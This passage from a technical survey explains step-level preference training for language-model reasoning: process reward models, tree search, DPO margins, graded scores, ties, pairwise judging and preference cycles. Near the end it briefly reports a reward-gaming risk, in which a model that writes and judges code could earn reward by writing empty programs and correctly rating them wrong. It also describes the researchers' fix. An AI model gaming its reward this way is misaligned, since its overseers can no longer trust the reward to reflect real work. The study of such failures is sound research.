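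A tree search tries different next steps from the same point. Each step's value combines the PRM's score for that step with the results of the branches that follow it. Two alternatives become a training pair if their values differ by more than a set amount.

The trained model exactly matched the reference answer on 34.5% of questions, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 32.0% for Search-R1, which learned from final answers. The trained model's lead was largest on a benchmark of questions that combine several facts (44.1% to 34.9%), but Search-R1 was slightly ahead on two others. The methods also differ in their training data, so a more direct test of the PRM is to build the pairs without it, using only the quality of the final answers. A model trained on those pairs reached 32.7%, so the PRM's verdicts added 1.8 points.

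Kim and colleagues also tried two other ways of learning from their search data. Imitation reached 30.2%, and KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, reached 28.0%. In this experiment, pairwise comparison was the best way to train on the step judgments.

### Where the graded information comes from

All these methods rely on a separate source to judge the steps before forming pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* lists the usual sources as PRMs, tree searches and stronger language models. The comparison keeps part of their judgment, but it can't correct a scorer that mistakes a sound step for an error.

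Tree search gives each step a numerical value, but a preference pair records only which step has the higher value. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, give each finished solution +1 or −1 and average these results back along the branches. The step with the higher average is preferred. DPO therefore gets the same pair whether the values are 0.8 and −0.4 or 0.3 and 0.2. To use the values as well, Chen and colleagues train a second output of the model to predict them, and use it to guide the search for an answer. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* combines outcome checks with the model's evaluation of its own steps. With the resulting pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model gained almost 6 points on both grade-school problems and MATH.

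*GPO* (2025) proves that if the advantage $A$ of each step determines the preferences, step-level DPO has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A/\beta}$. In the two-equation example, a good elimination step had an advantage of +0.35 and a false equation had one of −0.40. With $\beta = 0.5$, their weights are 2.0 and 0.45, so the sizes of the advantages matter. But as with whole attempts, step pairs can convey those sizes to the policy only if the better step sometimes loses.

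### Writing the size into the pair

A developer who already has scores can put the difference into the loss. One general form is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is the stated margin. At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes every pair with a strength of 0.5. With the olympiad marks as margins, the strength is 0.73 for C over D, 0.88 for A over B and 0.98 for B over C. Large differences thus get up to twice the push, and training keeps up the pressure for longer. Labels of willingness to pay, by contrast, set an exact target for the gap. *CPL* (2024) likewise adds estimated advantages to step-level DPO, on the grounds that they vary greatly from pair to pair.

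Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use scores to choose the pairs. A model solves each problem with eight different strategies, such as working backward or verifying each step. A language model then scores each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. Training has two phases:

- The first pairs the best strategy for a problem with each of the other seven.
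- The second pairs solutions that use the same strategy, usually an original and a corrected version. A quarter of these pairs differ by less than 0.15, so that the model also learns small improvements.

The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of 150 problems.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Step-DPO | 66.8% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
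| Continuous utilities | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| Both | 71.9% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

The advantage over Step-DPO is four to seven problems per set, and may come from learning to choose a strategy rather than from the finer scores. When Mohsin and colleagues varied the amount of second-phase data, ordinary right-or-wrong DPO was slightly ahead of the graded method with a quarter of the data. With all of it, the graded method won 58.9% of test comparisons, compared with 56.4% for ordinary DPO.

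Mohsin and colleagues also prove that DPO recovers the exact score differences, up to a constant for each problem. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry noise, under which a perfect solution would beat a worthless one only 73% of the time. In the pairs they describe, the higher-scoring solution always wins, so the theorem doesn't directly cover those pairs. They did find, however, that the policy's implied scores closely followed the original ones ($R^2 = 0.97$).

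According to another of their theorems, ranking $K$ solutions to each problem takes a number of comparisons proportional to $K^2 \log K$ but only $K$ scores, which they describe as a 24-fold saving for eight solutions. But eight solutions form only 28 different pairs, and a good sorting method can rank them with 16 error-free comparisons. The saving is then twofold, provided the scores are exact too.

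### Ties and pairs of failures

DPO needs a winner in every pair, so developers usually discard ties, even though a tie means that the gap between two responses is small. Without ties, error-free comparisons of the olympiad attempts can't show whether B is worth 5 points or 2. Suppose the judge declares a tie whenever two attempts are within one point of each other. C and D tie in either case, but B ties with C only if B is worth 2, so the judge's answers now distinguish the two values. They still wouldn't distinguish 5 points from 3, because B ties with nothing at either value.

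Labels based on final answers treat all failures as tied, and so leave out the comparison of B with D. Liao and colleagues keep such comparisons. They collect ten solutions per problem, have ChatGPT score each one with a correct solution as a reference, and train on the whole ranked list. If $v_i$ and $v_j$ are two solutions' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight of their comparison includes the factor

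$$\big|2^{v_i} - 2^{v_j}\big|$$

With the olympiad marks divided by 7, this is 0.36 for A over B, 0.54 for B over C and 0.10 for C over D. A comparison between two failures can therefore count more than one between a success and a near miss. A second factor gives extra weight to pairs that are far apart in the current ranking, especially near the top. This method beat DPO on four datasets with all five models that Liao and colleagues tested. But it has the same risk as other forms of partial credit, since a policy that learns to prefer B to C is rewarded for better failures.

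### When comparing is more reliable than scoring

The case for comparisons so far takes the scores as given. But people and models have to produce those scores, and they may be more accurate at picking the better of two attempts than at scoring each one. Suppose a grader marks A and B separately, and each mark has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A then gets the higher mark 76% of the time. If seeing the attempts side by side halves the error in the judged difference, the grader puts A first 92% of the time.

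In *When Is It Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2014) ran a variety of tasks with online workers. Comparisons were usually faster and less noisy than scores, but each one carried less information. They concluded that comparisons give better estimates of the underlying values only when their noise is low enough, which depends on the task and the judge.

Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does, already removes a grader's general leniency, but it can't separate attempts that the grader gave the same top mark.

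That problem is common in *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had language models choose among their own solutions. On one programming problem, a model that scored its 16 programs separately gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. It picked a program that was too slow for large inputs. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose a correct one with a faster algorithm.

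Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 judgments, so Singh and colleagues run a tournament. Each solution first meets a few opponents. After that, the tournament mostly pairs solutions with similar results, where another comparison is most informative. In each comparison, the model gives both solutions a rating from 1 to 10, and the result gets the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\, \tau\right)$$

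where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the ratings and $\tau$ is a small minimum. A result of 9 to 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one of 6 to 5 has 0.11. A solution's final score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Task and model | Scored separately | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Programming contests, GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Programming contests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
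| Repairs to real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The pairwise method can use more judgments, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When each method had 64 calls to Qwen3-4B-Instruct for both writing and checking programs, separate scoring reached about 33% on programming benchmarks and pairwise comparison reached about 45%.

The model rates both solutions and the size of the difference affects the ranking, so the method isn't purely ordinal. The results are strong evidence for judging attempts side by side, but not for discarding the ratings afterward.

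Singh and colleagues also trained one model to write programs and to judge them in pairs. After selecting among 16 programs, it solved 53.9% of one set of programming problems. A model trained to judge programs one at a time, with the same division of training between writing and judging, solved 47.4%. Learning to compare also raised accuracy without selection, by 2.7 to 8.7 points on the three benchmarks relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward for writing programs was still binary, however, and test results determined whether the model's ratings were right.

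When both programs in a pair could be wrong, the model could earn the judge's reward by writing empty programs and then correctly rating them as wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore required at least one correct program in every pair. This problem doesn't rule out ranking failures by quality, as Liao and colleagues do, but it shows how such pairs can backfire when the same model writes and judges the programs.

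### Preferences that form a cycle

Comparisons can also record a pattern that no set of scores can represent. Suppose a judge considers three correct proofs and prefers whichever of two is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 |
| Clarity | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 1 |
| Brevity | Proof 3 | Proof 1 | Proof 2 |

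Suppose a judge always prefers proof 1 to proof 2, proof 2 to proof 3, and proof 3 to proof 1. Giving each proof a single score cannot reproduce these preferences, because proof 1 would have to score higher than itself. With equal numbers of judgments for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three proofs the same score and predicts that the judge will choose each proof in a pair 50% of the time. DPO has the same limitation because its implied reward is also a single score for each response.

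A preference model that takes both responses as input can represent the cycle. Nash learning from human feedback can then train a policy that writes each of the three proofs a third of the time, so that no alternative beats it on average. Representing cycles matters most when quality has several dimensions with no agreed weights. A marking scheme fixes those weights in advance, and its totals can never form a cycle. If correctness is the only criterion, a cycle among proofs means that at least one of the judgments is wrong.
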